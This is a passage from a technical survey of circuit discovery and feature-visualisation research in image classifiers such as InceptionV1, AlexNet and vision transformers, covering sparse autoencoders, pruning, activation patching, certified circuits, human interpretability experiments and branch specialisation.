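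Liv Gorton, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on the network's first five layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. In mixed3b, the layer with the ten curve neurons, Gorton covered only the branch with 5×5 filters, which contains most of them. Some of the learned features responded to artificial curves much as the known neurons do. Others filled several gaps in the curve detector family by responding to orientations that no neuron covers.

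The autoencoders also split some neurons into simpler parts. Neuron 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, and more strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoders split its activity into a general boundary feature and a fur-boundary feature with the same orientation. Neuron 44 in conv2d1, which the circuits group could not categorise, split into brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters.

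Neuron 359 in mixed3b, one of the double-curve neurons, split less cleanly. Gorton found a feature for each of the two curves and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a higher $\lambda$. The peak activation of the double-curve feature fell, and those of the single-curve features rose. This is consistent with an autoencoder error, but it also means that the list of features depends on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$.

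Gorton presented these results as examples and did not try to establish how common they are. The evidence for the new curve detectors is also narrower than the evidence for the old ones, because it covers what activates them but not how the weights build them. If orientation is one continuous loop, as *Structuring Sparsity* treats it, a larger dictionary may just cut the loop into more pieces. The gaps in the neuron family were real, but the number of curve features that fill them may not be a fixed property of the network.

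*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* later used a variant of the method to study the network's branches. However, most methods for finding circuits in image models still work with whole neurons or larger units, so they can include a neuron with several meanings in a circuit because of the wrong meaning.

### Pruning connections

Pruning starts from one neuron and removes connections for as long as the neuron keeps behaving roughly as before. In *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez proceeded as follows:

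1. Run a set of pictures through the network and record the target neuron's activations.
2. Give each connection a score by multiplying what it contributes, $a$, by the gradient $\partial f/\partial a$, which is the rate at which the target $f$ would change if the contribution changed. The score is the average size of this product over all positions, summed over the pictures.
3. Keep the connections with the highest scores and set the rest to zero.
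4. Run the pictures through what remains and compare the target's activations with the originals.

A connection that contributes 4 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 2 (4 × 0.5), and one that contributes 0.1 with a gradient of 3 scores 0.3. A connection with a large weight can still score low if the earlier neuron rarely fires or the target barely depends on the result. Engineers who prune networks for speed usually retrain them after each cut, but Hamblin and colleagues did not, because retraining would create a new circuit instead of uncovering an existing one.

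They tried this on 60 neurons in each of several ImageNet classifiers, including InceptionV1 and AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers. They chose the neurons at random, so the results also give some idea of how common small circuits are. In all the networks, circuits selected using gradient-based scores preserved the neurons' behaviour better than circuits selected by weight size, which casts some doubt on diagrams that keep only the largest weights.

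Neurons varied widely in how many connections could be pruned before their behaviour changed. For neuron 56 in AlexNet's third layer, keeping just 13 of the 12,864 connections leading to it produced activations that correlated highly with the originals. The optimised image for this neuron looked complicated, but the strongest path in the circuit mostly detected a magenta dot to the right of centre. Other neurons lost their behaviour quickly as connections were removed. Some features therefore have circuits small enough to draw in full, but a given feature may not.

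These tests measured faithfulness as the absolute value of the correlation between the circuit's activations and the original ones over 2,000 images. This measure ignores scale and sign, so a circuit whose output was half as strong as the original, or had the opposite sign, could score a perfect 1 even though the next layer would receive quite different input. The same 2,000 images were used to choose the connections, so the results don't show whether the circuits would remain faithful on another dataset.

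Hamblin and colleagues also used pruning to test an idea from circuits read by hand, that polysemantic neurons mix separate computations. One neuron in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If the neuron is detecting a property that both share but people overlook, a circuit that preserves one response should preserve the other. But when the researchers pruned to preserve the response to terriers, the response to metal faded first, and the reverse happened when they pruned for metal. The two circuits shared most of their connections in the first layer and diverged in later layers. When they instead divided the pictures at random, so that both halves contained terriers and metal, the resulting circuits were nearly the same.

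### The car circuit again

In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) made the most direct check of a circuit read by hand, searching for InceptionV1's car detector circuit without using the weight diagram. They started with 100 pictures of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and scored every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by its influence on the later one. They then chose five neurons per layer and went back and forth through the layers, replacing neurons until they had the most strongly connected set they could find.

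Rajaram and colleagues' circuit contained all four neurons from the hand-drawn diagram, the three part detectors in mixed4b and the car detector in mixed4c. Five neurons picked at random from a layer of several hundred would almost never include all three part detectors. The circuit also contained four more neurons in mixed4c that respond to cars, along with others in mixed4b and mixed4d, so the diagram's neurons do matter for cars, but the diagram was incomplete. The scores do not account for where in the picture each neuron fires, so they do not test the claim that the car detector responds to windows above wheels.

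To measure the circuit's importance, Rajaram and colleagues removed it by replacing its activations with those from a picture of a banana. This changed the network's output on pictures of sports cars more than removing circuits selected by weight size, by influence on the output, or at random.

For a more controlled test, the researchers made pictures that each combined two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, and retrained InceptionV1 to name the pair. They then used 25 pictures to find a circuit for each object, and cut it. After they cut the sports-car circuit, the network could no longer identify the car in a picture of a sports car and a loafer, and was about equally likely to choose any of the pairs that included a loafer. Removing neurons chosen by weight size had a negligible effect. The comparison is a little unfair to hand-reading, where a person also inspects what the neurons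 detect, but it suggests that weight size alone is a poor guide to which neurons matter.

These experiments show that the circuits are necessary but not that they are sufficient, which Rajaram and colleagues deliberately did not require. The retrained network was also an easy case, because its training task rewarded it for representing each object separately. Their best evidence that a circuit carries over to new pictures comes from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions and can be misled by words written in the picture. Using a small sample of pictures, they found a circuit for reading text and removed it. Accuracy on separate pictures of traffic lights with the wrong colour written on them then rose from 3% to 87%.

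A later method, *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), starts from a single picture and extracts many small circuits, each for one concept in the picture. In an example with the residual network ResNet-50, one picture yielded 20 circuits.

### Patching activations in vision transformers

Setting a connection to zero can put a network into a state that no real picture would produce. Activation patching avoids this by replacing a connection's value with one from another picture. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to vision transformers in a method called Vi-CD.

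For a zebra circuit, they take a photograph $x$ that the model classifies correctly and make a second version $\tilde{x}$, in which software has cut out the zebra and filled the hole with plausible background. The model processes both. An edge is the contribution $r_u$ that one component $u$, such as an attention head, makes through the residual stream to the input of a later component $v$. The patched input to $v$ is

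$$\text{in}_v=\sum_u \big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is still in the circuit and 0 if it is not. All edges begin in the circuit. The program switches one edge at a time to its value from the zebra-free picture. If the zebra score barely falls, the edge stays switched, and if it falls by more than a set threshold, the program restores the edge. The edges that remain at the end are the circuit.

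Żukowska and colleagues adapted this procedure from ACDC, a method for language models. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ACDC picked 68 of 32,000 edges in the small language model GPT-2, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. But testing edges one by one is slow. *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024) describes a faster alternative, attribution patching, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients. Other researchers have developed several versions of it.

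Żukowska and colleagues tested the methods on the vision transformer ViT-B. They measured faithfulness as the accuracy on the target class when only the circuit's edges carried information from the real image. The slow method's circuits were nearly perfectly faithful with fewer than 10% of the edges. The best gradient-based method needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and a simpler one did little better than removing edges at random.

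The circuits changed somewhat when Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search with different samples of 128 pictures of the same class. The overlap between circuits, meaning shared edges divided by all edges in either, was between 0.6 and 0.8, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 75 to 89. Larger samples gave more consistent circuits, and edges that begin at attention heads were the least stable. All the samples came from the same kind of photograph, and Żukowska and colleagues left the effect of changing the kind of picture to future work.

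### Category circuits in AlexNet

Estimates of how small a circuit can be are less consistent for AlexNet, a simpler network. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) pruned AlexNet separately for each of its 1,000 output categories. To test a circuit, they used it to compute the score for its own category and the full network to compute the other 999. They measured how often the combined scores correctly identified the category, minus how often they identified it in pictures of something else. They also adjusted one constant per circuit, because pruning can shift all of its scores up or down.

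The circuits averaged 47.5% by this measure on ImageNet pictures that Andrade and Konkle had not used for pruning, compared with 52.3% for the full network. They reported an average sparsity of 45.3% without defining the term. If sparsity means the share of connections removed, as it usually does, an average circuit kept a little more than half of the network's connections.

An earlier abstract from the same project, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025), reported much smaller circuits: a median of 5.0% of the connections was enough for 85% of the full network's score. The two abstracts use different accuracy targets and different averages, which probably explains some of the gap. Because the project's estimates for one network range from 5% of the connections to about half, a circuit's size means little unless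 the procedure and accuracy target are also given.

### Circuits with a stability guarantee

If swapping a few pictures changes the circuit, the circuit may reflect those pictures more than the category. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a procedure that can be added to any method for finding circuits. The procedure deletes each picture with a probability of 60%, finds a circuit from those that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a channel in the final circuit if more than 95% of the runs include it, and certifies the channel as excluded if more than 95% leave it out. It drops all other channels as unstable.

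The resulting guarantee has a simple basis. Suppose that someone swaps one picture for another. In 60% of the runs the random deletion removes that picture anyway, so the swap can affect at most 40% of them. A channel that appeared in 95% of the runs would still appear in at least 55%, a majority. With two swaps, both pictures are absent from only 36% of the runs, so the share that one can guarantee drops to 31%. In general, the number of changes covered is

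$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

where $p$ is the deletion probability and $\tau$ the required share of runs. The default settings for image models therefore protect against a single added, removed or swapped picture. With larger picture sets and other settings, Anani and colleagues reached 59 changes.

They tested sufficiency by setting every channel outside the circuit to zero and measuring accuracy on pictures of the circuit's own class. They found the circuits with ordinary ImageNet pictures, for 100 randomly chosen classes, and then tried them on four other datasets. ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, OOD-CV varies conditions such as pose and weather, ImageNet-C adds blur and other damage, and ImageNet-O contains anomalous objects. For ResNet-101, a residual network, the results were as follows, with the share of channels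 kept in brackets:

| Test pictures | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

Each figure is for the circuit size that gave the highest accuracy on that dataset, which makes both kinds of circuit look better, but the certified circuits were still smaller and more accurate in every comparison. When Anani and colleagues repeated the search using the shifted pictures, the certified circuits generally resembled their originals more closely than the ordinary ones did, except on ImageNet-O, where both varied widely.

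### Whether a sufficient part is the mechanism

A circuit that can recognise crocodiles by itself isn't necessarily how the network recognises them. On ImageNet-A, the full network is right on 7% of the pictures and the certified circuits on 94%, so on at least 87% of them the circuit gives the correct answer and the network does not. The circuit isn't reproducing the network's behaviour on those pictures. Andrade and colleagues saw something similar in AlexNet, where the median circuit at its best scored 188% of the full network's figure with only 13.3% of the connections. They suggested that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. If so, that inhibition is part of how the network reaches its answers, including the wrong ones, and pruning has removed it.

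Some of the improvement may also come from how Anani and colleagues measured accuracy. They tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%. Andrade and Konkle guarded against this by subtracting false alarms. As a different check, Żukowska and colleagues joined the circuits for two classes and found that the combined circuit could tell the classes apart.

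Finding the features that identify an object is also different from finding the features the network uses to identify it. In the certified circuit for digital watches, the stable channels responded to watch faces and dials. Many of the channels that the procedure dropped responded to hands and wrists, which Anani and colleagues regarded as spurious cues. But if the network uses wrists to recognize watches, the wrist channels are part of its mechanism, and anyone checking the classifier for reliance on spurious cues would want to see them.

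Vi-CD has a related limitation. The background is the same in both versions of a picture, so switching edges that carry only background information makes no difference, and the program removes them. The removed edges still carry that information during the test, so "fewer than 10% of the edges" is the share needed to add the zebra when the other edges already supply the savannah. The model might do worse if those other edges carried nothing.

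Even when the test is fair, redundancy can make the resulting circuit depend on the order in which the program tests edges. Suppose two edges carry the same evidence and either is enough. The program removes the first one it tests because the score doesn't drop, then keeps the second because removing it too would lower the score. Either edge gives a sufficient circuit, but the full network uses both. Żukowska and colleagues interpret the differences between their runs in this way, and suggest thinking of a distribution of plausible circuits instead of a single correct one. Some of the variation could equally come from small samples, since the circuits became more alike as the samples grew. In small networks, researchers have proved that several different circuits can fit the same behaviour.

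Another kind of evidence comes from removing a circuit and comparing the effect with that of removing a random set of the same size. Żukowska and colleagues did this in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, by finding circuits that respond to misleading text and subtracting the text signal along their edges. This reduced how often large words on a picture fooled the model from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Using random edges had much less effect. In another test, with weapon words added to captions, the model's error rate fell from 11.7% to about 5% with weapon circuits but also to about 9% with random edges, so nearly half of the improvement didn't depend on the particular circuit. Removal can also wrongly suggest that an edge doesn't matter, because cutting one of two redundant edges changes nothing.

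A stricter test of whether a circuit is the mechanism would compare its predictions with the full network's on each image, including images of other classes and images the network misclassifies. For example, ResNet-101 misses most of the crocodiles in ImageNet-A, so a circuit that explained how it classifies crocodiles would have to miss most of them too.

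## Experiments on how far visualisations depend on the method and the viewer

Automated methods can choose the connections in a circuit, but a person still has to look at pictures and decide what a neuron detects, such as wheels or dog heads. That decision may depend on the settings of the program that makes the pictures, which pictures and neurons the researcher shows, and how the viewer interprets them. Since 2020, researchers based mainly in Tübingen have measured these effects with human judges, in experiments that often used InceptionV1.

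### How the settings shape a picture

Feature visualisation keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of an image. Let $A_k(x)$ be the activation of channel $k$ on image $x$, averaged over all positions. To make $n$ images for the channel, the program tries to maximise

$$J=\sum_{m=1}^{n}A_k\big(T(x_m)\big)+\beta\,D(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

Here $T$ is a small random shift or rotation that changes at every step, $D$ measures how much the images differ from one another, and $\beta$ is the weight given to that difference. The program starts from random noise, computes how $J$ changes with each pixel, and adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises $J$. It repeats this for up to several thousand steps.

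Without the random shifts, the program tends to find noisy patterns that activate the channel strongly but mean nothing to a person. Such patterns often depend on the exact alignment of pixels, so the shifts disrupt them and favour broader shapes. The images therefore look natural partly because researchers designed the procedure to make them so. If $\beta$ is zero, all $n$ images may show the same thing even when the channel also responds to something else, and if it is too high, the images differ more but activate the channel less.

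The starting noise can also determine what the image shows. Suppose a neuron's activation is the larger of $c$ and $0.9v$, where $c$ is the amount of cat in the image and $v$ the amount of car, each between 0 and 1. If the noise has $c=0.2$ and $v=0.1$, a small change raises the activation only if it adds more cat, so the program draws a cat. If the noise has $c=0.1$ and $v=0.2$, the program draws a car and stops at an activation of 0.9, although a cat would have reached 1. Either image alone would show only one of the two things the neuron detects.

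Even when a search finds the image that activates a neuron most, that image can be misleading. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random static. The image that activates it most may be a plain grey square, because grey is the most likely value for each pixel taken separately. Real static almost never looks like one, so the optimised image would look nothing like the images the neuron normally responds to.

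Researchers had mostly tuned these settings on InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that fixed values did not carry over to other networks, and that in extreme cases two neurons in the same layer needed different ones. They therefore gave each neuron the largest $\beta$ they could find at which the images still activated it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. They abandoned synthetic images for vision transformers. A published method produced recognisable pictures of these networks' features only with a step that added large-scale noise. When visualisations of a new architecture look worse, it can be hard to know whether the network or the tuning is responsible.

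### Matching pictures to a neuron

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much people learn from these images. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 on one side and nine that activated it least on the other. In the middle were two new photographs, one from each extreme, and participants had to pick the one that activated the channel strongly. Someone guessing would be right half the time.

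In the first experiment, ten participants answered correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline for feature visualisation to beat.

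A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied what people saw. With a single strongly activating reference image, they were right 73% of the time for photographs and about 64% for synthetic images. With nine images from each extreme, as in the first experiment, the figures were 91% and 72%. The result for synthetic images was ten points lower than in the first experiment, so the size of their disadvantage is uncertain, but people did worse with them than with photographs in every arrangement.

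The experiments also tested whether published examples are unusually clear. People did slightly better on channels researchers had picked as interpretable than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. So hand-picking does not seem to explain the results, though a study this small could miss a modest effect.

People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Participants differed much more in how intuitive they found the synthetic images as explanations of particular photographs. Some rated them highly and others poorly, and the average was neutral. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right photograph. A correct choice doesn't show that someone could say what the neuron detects, since matching colours or textures may be enough.

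### Predicting what happens when part of a picture is hidden

Supporters of feature visualisation argue that it shows what causes a neuron to fire. Photographs of dogs contain eyes, fur and snouts together, whereas an optimised image should contain only what raises the neuron's activation. If people can learn the cause from the optimised image, they should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph affects the activation.

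Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 online participants and two experts, who were the study's first authors. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

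Without any reference images, participants were right 60% of the time. Synthetic images raised this to about 67%, but had no clear advantage over photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. A person who ignored the channel and always chose the copy that left the main object more visible would have scored about 63%. The reference images helped, but participants who saw them scored only about four points higher than this simple rule would have.

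Inattention probably doesn't explain the errors, because the two experts did only one to six points better. The test itself may account for some of them, since a large square can cover several features at once, and people tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation. The result concerns what people can learn from the images, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that curves cause the curve neurons to fire.

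Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how often participants made the same choices, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of trials on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The average kappa values were no higher than 0.40. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.40 means that two people agree on 70% of trials. People who saw synthetic images were relatively inconsistent with one another, perhaps because photographs are more familiar. These figures are for choices between two pictures, and people might agree even less if they had to describe a neuron in their own words.

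### InceptionV1 among newer models

Larger networks might have clearer neurons because they have more room to give each feature its own neuron. The 2023 comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with the matching task. More than 1,900 online participants judged 767 randomly selected neurons from nine models, ranging in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some models had trained on about a million ImageNet pictures and others on 400 million pictures from the web.

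With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored lower. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of ten percentage points, so it may have missed smaller ones. The results suggest that people can interpret individual neurons about equally well in several architectures using pictures, at least with those that activate a neuron most or least strongly.

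Reference images help much less away from the extremes of a neuron's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task on two models, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP, using photographs from the 99th percentile of each neuron's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Neurons that were easy to interpret at the extremes were not reliably easy to interpret at these lower levels.

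This is a serious problem for labels based on the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly, since most of its activity is weaker. Cammarata's labels for the curve neuron also seemed less reliable at low activations. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the less extreme photographs formed a separate group, which would have made the task unfair, but the activations tapered off smoothly with no sign of a second peak.

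The study looked only at individual neurons, so a model with a low score may still have understandable features that are spread over several neurons. The small differences between models are therefore direct evidence about how well neurons work as units of interpretation, but only indirect evidence about whether the networks learned similar features.

### An automated score

Testing every neuron of InceptionV1 with people would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how alike two pictures look to people. Let $f(q,e)$ be the similarity of a test photograph $q$ to a reference image $e$. The program averages this over the strongly activating references $E^+$ and the weakly activating ones $E^-$, and takes the difference:

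$$\Delta(q)=\frac{1}{|E^+|}\sum_{e\in E^+}f(q,e)-\frac{1}{|E^-|}\sum_{e\in E^-}f(q,e)$$

If $q^+$ is the photograph that activates the neuron strongly and $q^-$ the other one, the estimated probability of choosing correctly is

$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability rises. If $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.4 to the weak ones, its difference is 0.2. If $q^-$ has similarities of 0.3 and 0.5, its difference is −0.2. The bracket is then 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4, so $p$ is above 50%. The neuron's machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 such trials.

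The score had a correlation of 0.80 with the human results for individual neurons. Noise in the human results would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to predict results for untested neurons. For InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested them on 236 new participants. People found the high-scoring neurons easier than random ones, and the low-scoring neurons harder.

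Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. InceptionV1 ranked first. The model averages ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, but more accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. A single ResNet-50 showed the same trade-off during training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then fell as accuracy improved. They suggested that networks first learn simple features, such as colours, and later replace them with more complex ones.

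If the ranking is right, the circuits researchers studied an unusually interpretable network, and their estimates of how many neurons a person can understand may be too high for other models. The averages fall in a narrow range, which suggests that the difference is moderate for most neurons, though some models have a group of neurons that score barely above chance.

The program does well whenever the strongly activating pictures look alike and differ from the weakly activating ones. It uses neither a description of the neuron nor the weights. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because its random filters respond to colour. The program closely predicts human performance, so the matching task may mostly measure visual similarity. A neuron can pass it even if nobody understands the neuron's role in the network.

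In an exploratory comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference in score between a layer's original neurons and the features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder. This seems to conflict with Gorton's examples of neurons that autoencoders had split into simpler parts. One possible reason is that a feature can be simpler without the images that activate it most strongly looking more alike.

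### Whether synthetic images and photographs take the same route

A feature visualisation is supposed to explain how a network handles ordinary pictures. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in InceptionV1. They made synthetic images for units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known category. If the synthetic image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

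For each layer, they measured how similar two sets of activations were with a rank correlation, $r$, which compares the order of the activations rather than their exact sizes. They then placed the result on a scale:

$$\frac{r_{\text{synthetic}}-r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{synthetic}}$ is the similarity between a synthetic image and photographs of its own category, $r_{\text{same}}$ is the similarity between photographs of the same category, and $r_{\text{different}}$ is the similarity between photographs of different categories. With invented values of 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the result is 0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 0.1, so the synthetic image is hardly more similar to photographs of its own category than a photograph from a different category would be.

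For roughly the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the result was close to zero, meaning that a synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

This is strong evidence against using the image for a category as a guide to the layers before it, but weaker evidence against the curve detectors. An image optimised for a neuron in mixed3b passes only through the early layers, whereas Geirhos and colleagues tested images optimised for the end of the network. They accepted that the two kinds of image might differ in low-level details but expected them to agree in the layers that detect parts of objects. Repeating the comparison for neurons in the middle layers would show whether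 the problem affects the images that circuits researchers used most.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations misrepresent it.

### What a maximum can reveal

Finding the images that activate a neuron most and least is the same as finding the highest and lowest points of a mathematical function. Geirhos and colleagues asked what these points reveal about the neuron's response to any other image. Consider two invented neurons whose input is a single number $x$ between 0 and 1:

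$$f_1(x)=x^{10},\qquad f_2(x)=1-(1-x)^{10}$$

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x=1$, so perfect visualisations of the two would be identical. Yet at $x=0.5$ the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999. Always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5, and no rule based only on the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error.

Geirhos and colleagues proved this in general. For any method of predicting activations from the extremes, and for any neuron, there is another neuron with the same extremes on which the method's largest error is at least half the range:

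$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

The result still holds if one knows that the function is a neural network, that the network was produced by ordinary training, or that the function only ever rises. None of this knowledge guarantees a correct answer even to the easier question of whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. A guarantee requires much stronger knowledge, for example that the activation is a straight-line function of a single number. For the easier question, it can be enough to know that the activation changes only slowly from one image to the next.

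These theorems concern worst-case guarantees, so they don't show that neurons in a typical trained network behave as badly as $f_1$ and $f_2$. They also assume that the researcher has only the two extremes, whereas the curve study included photographs at many levels of activation and drawings at many angles. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form ideas, confirming them with other evidence, and always looking at dataset images too. Olah and colleagues had similarly treated optimised and dataset images together as a strong argument, since optimised images show what causes a neuron to activate and dataset images can reveal a second kind of stimulus.

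### Whether a claim about a circuit can fail

In October 2020, Leavitt and Morcos objected more broadly that interpretability research relied too much on intuition and too little on falsifiable hypotheses. An attractive picture can make people feel that they understand a network, whether or not it represents the network faithfully. Researchers can select examples that fit, deliberately or not, and people can see what they already expect in a picture, as in a Rorschach test. Leavitt and Morcos listed "Zoom In" among many works that made claims based only on visualisation or qualitative properties.

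These experiments had a precedent in tests of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly matter most to a network's decision. The maps often looked sensible, highlighting a cat's ears, for instance. But when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, several methods still produced nearly the same maps. The highlights largely followed edges in the picture, which people also find important, so the maps looked right even when they carried little information about the network.

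Leavitt and Morcos identified three assumptions that a picture of a single neuron encourages: that the picture represents the neuron's usual behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a clear part of the task, and that the neuron is typical of the network. The human experiments give good reason to doubt the first, because people's understanding fell quickly below the highest activations. Pictures alone cannot show whether the other two are true.

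"Zoom In" had anticipated part of this objection seven months earlier. Olah and colleagues wanted to study a network as biologists study an organism, by making factual claims about it and trying to prove them false. They called circuits "very much falsifiable", because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. For a small enough circuit, the prediction becomes a matter of mathematics. Such claims cover much less than the behaviour of a whole model, but Olah and colleagues hoped that larger claims could eventually be broken down into claims about circuits. They also defended qualitative work, pointing out that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result.

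The reply is right in principle. The claim that a car detector responds to windows above wheels would be easy to test by turning its grids of weights upside down. The edited neuron should respond more strongly to upside-down cars than to upright ones, and if it didn't, the account would be wrong or incomplete. It is harder to make an equally specific prediction from a feature visualisation, because the observation that it looks like a car doesn't imply a particular result for a further experiment.

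Researchers tested few of the original circuits in this way. For the dog-head circuit, the essay contains only a promise to edit the weights, and the test that Olah later reported covered one of the two directions. The closest equivalent for curves is the handmade replacement. Rajaram and colleagues removed the car circuit but did not test the arrangement of windows above wheels.

Automated methods change far more connections, but usually nobody has predicted the result, so they can show that a circuit is sufficient without testing anyone's explanation of it. The experiment by Hamblin and colleagues on the neuron for terriers and metal cylinders is an exception. It tested a prediction based on the idea that the neuron responds to a single property shared by both, and the prediction was false.

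Redundant pathways can also make a failed prediction hard to interpret. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by measuring the neurons that the detector feeds directly as well as the final classification, and by saying in advance which result would count against their hypothesis.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes a middle position in this dispute, describing the hypotheses in causal and mechanistic work as weakly to moderately falsifiable. That puts such work closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than purely visual work is. According to the paper, a properly falsifiable claim about a fault in a network needs a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success. Features that change with an autoencoder's settings do not obviously provide a stable unit. The curve neurons do, and the handmade version made definite predictions about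 their responses, but the researchers set no threshold for how closely the two had to match.

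## Measurements of modularity in the weights

Researchers have also looked for parts of a network that are each much larger than a single circuit, comparable to the regions of a brain. Some studied networks whose designers had separated parts of a layer. Others used an algorithm to search the weights for groups of neurons, which doesn't require anyone to decide what a neuron detects.

### Features that gather in one branch

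AlexNet's designers split its first two layers into two branches so that they could train it on two graphics processors. The branches exchange no information until after the second layer. After training, one branch contained black-and-white Gabor filters and the other contained detectors for broad areas of colour, although nothing in the training procedure required this division.

Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, gave the name "branch specialisation" to this tendency of related features to gather in one branch, and looked for it in other networks. In an ordinary layer, a neuron's position is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with their weights leaves the network unchanged. In a branched layer, the choice of branch matters because it limits which neurons can exchange information. They suspected a feedback loop in training, in which the early part of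 a branch benefits from supplying features that the later part can use, and the later part benefits from building on those features.

Voss and colleagues' clearest examples were the branches with 5×5 filters in InceptionV1. In mixed3a this branch has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons, but it contains all nine neurons that distinguish black-and-white from colour. In mixed3b it has 96 of 480 neurons and contains all 30 that relate to curves, including the detectors for double curves, circles and spirals. The 5×5 branch of mixed4a seemed to specialise in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but they had no complete list of that layer's features, so they could not give a count.

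The pattern was much weaker in the later layers of AlexNet, where they saw dozens of small clusters but had trouble ruling out noise. They thought specialisation was easiest to see when a branch was only a small part of its layer.

### Chance and filter size

If the nine colour-related neurons in mixed3a had landed in branches at random, the first would have had a 32 in 256 chance of being in the 5×5 branch, the second a 31 in 255 chance, and so on. The probability that all nine landed there is

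$$\frac{32}{256}\times\frac{31}{255}\times\dots\times\frac{24}{248}\approx 2.5\times10^{-9}$$

or about one in 400 million. For the 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b it is

$$\frac{96}{480}\times\frac{95}{479}\times\dots\times\frac{67}{451}\approx 1.7\times10^{-23}$$

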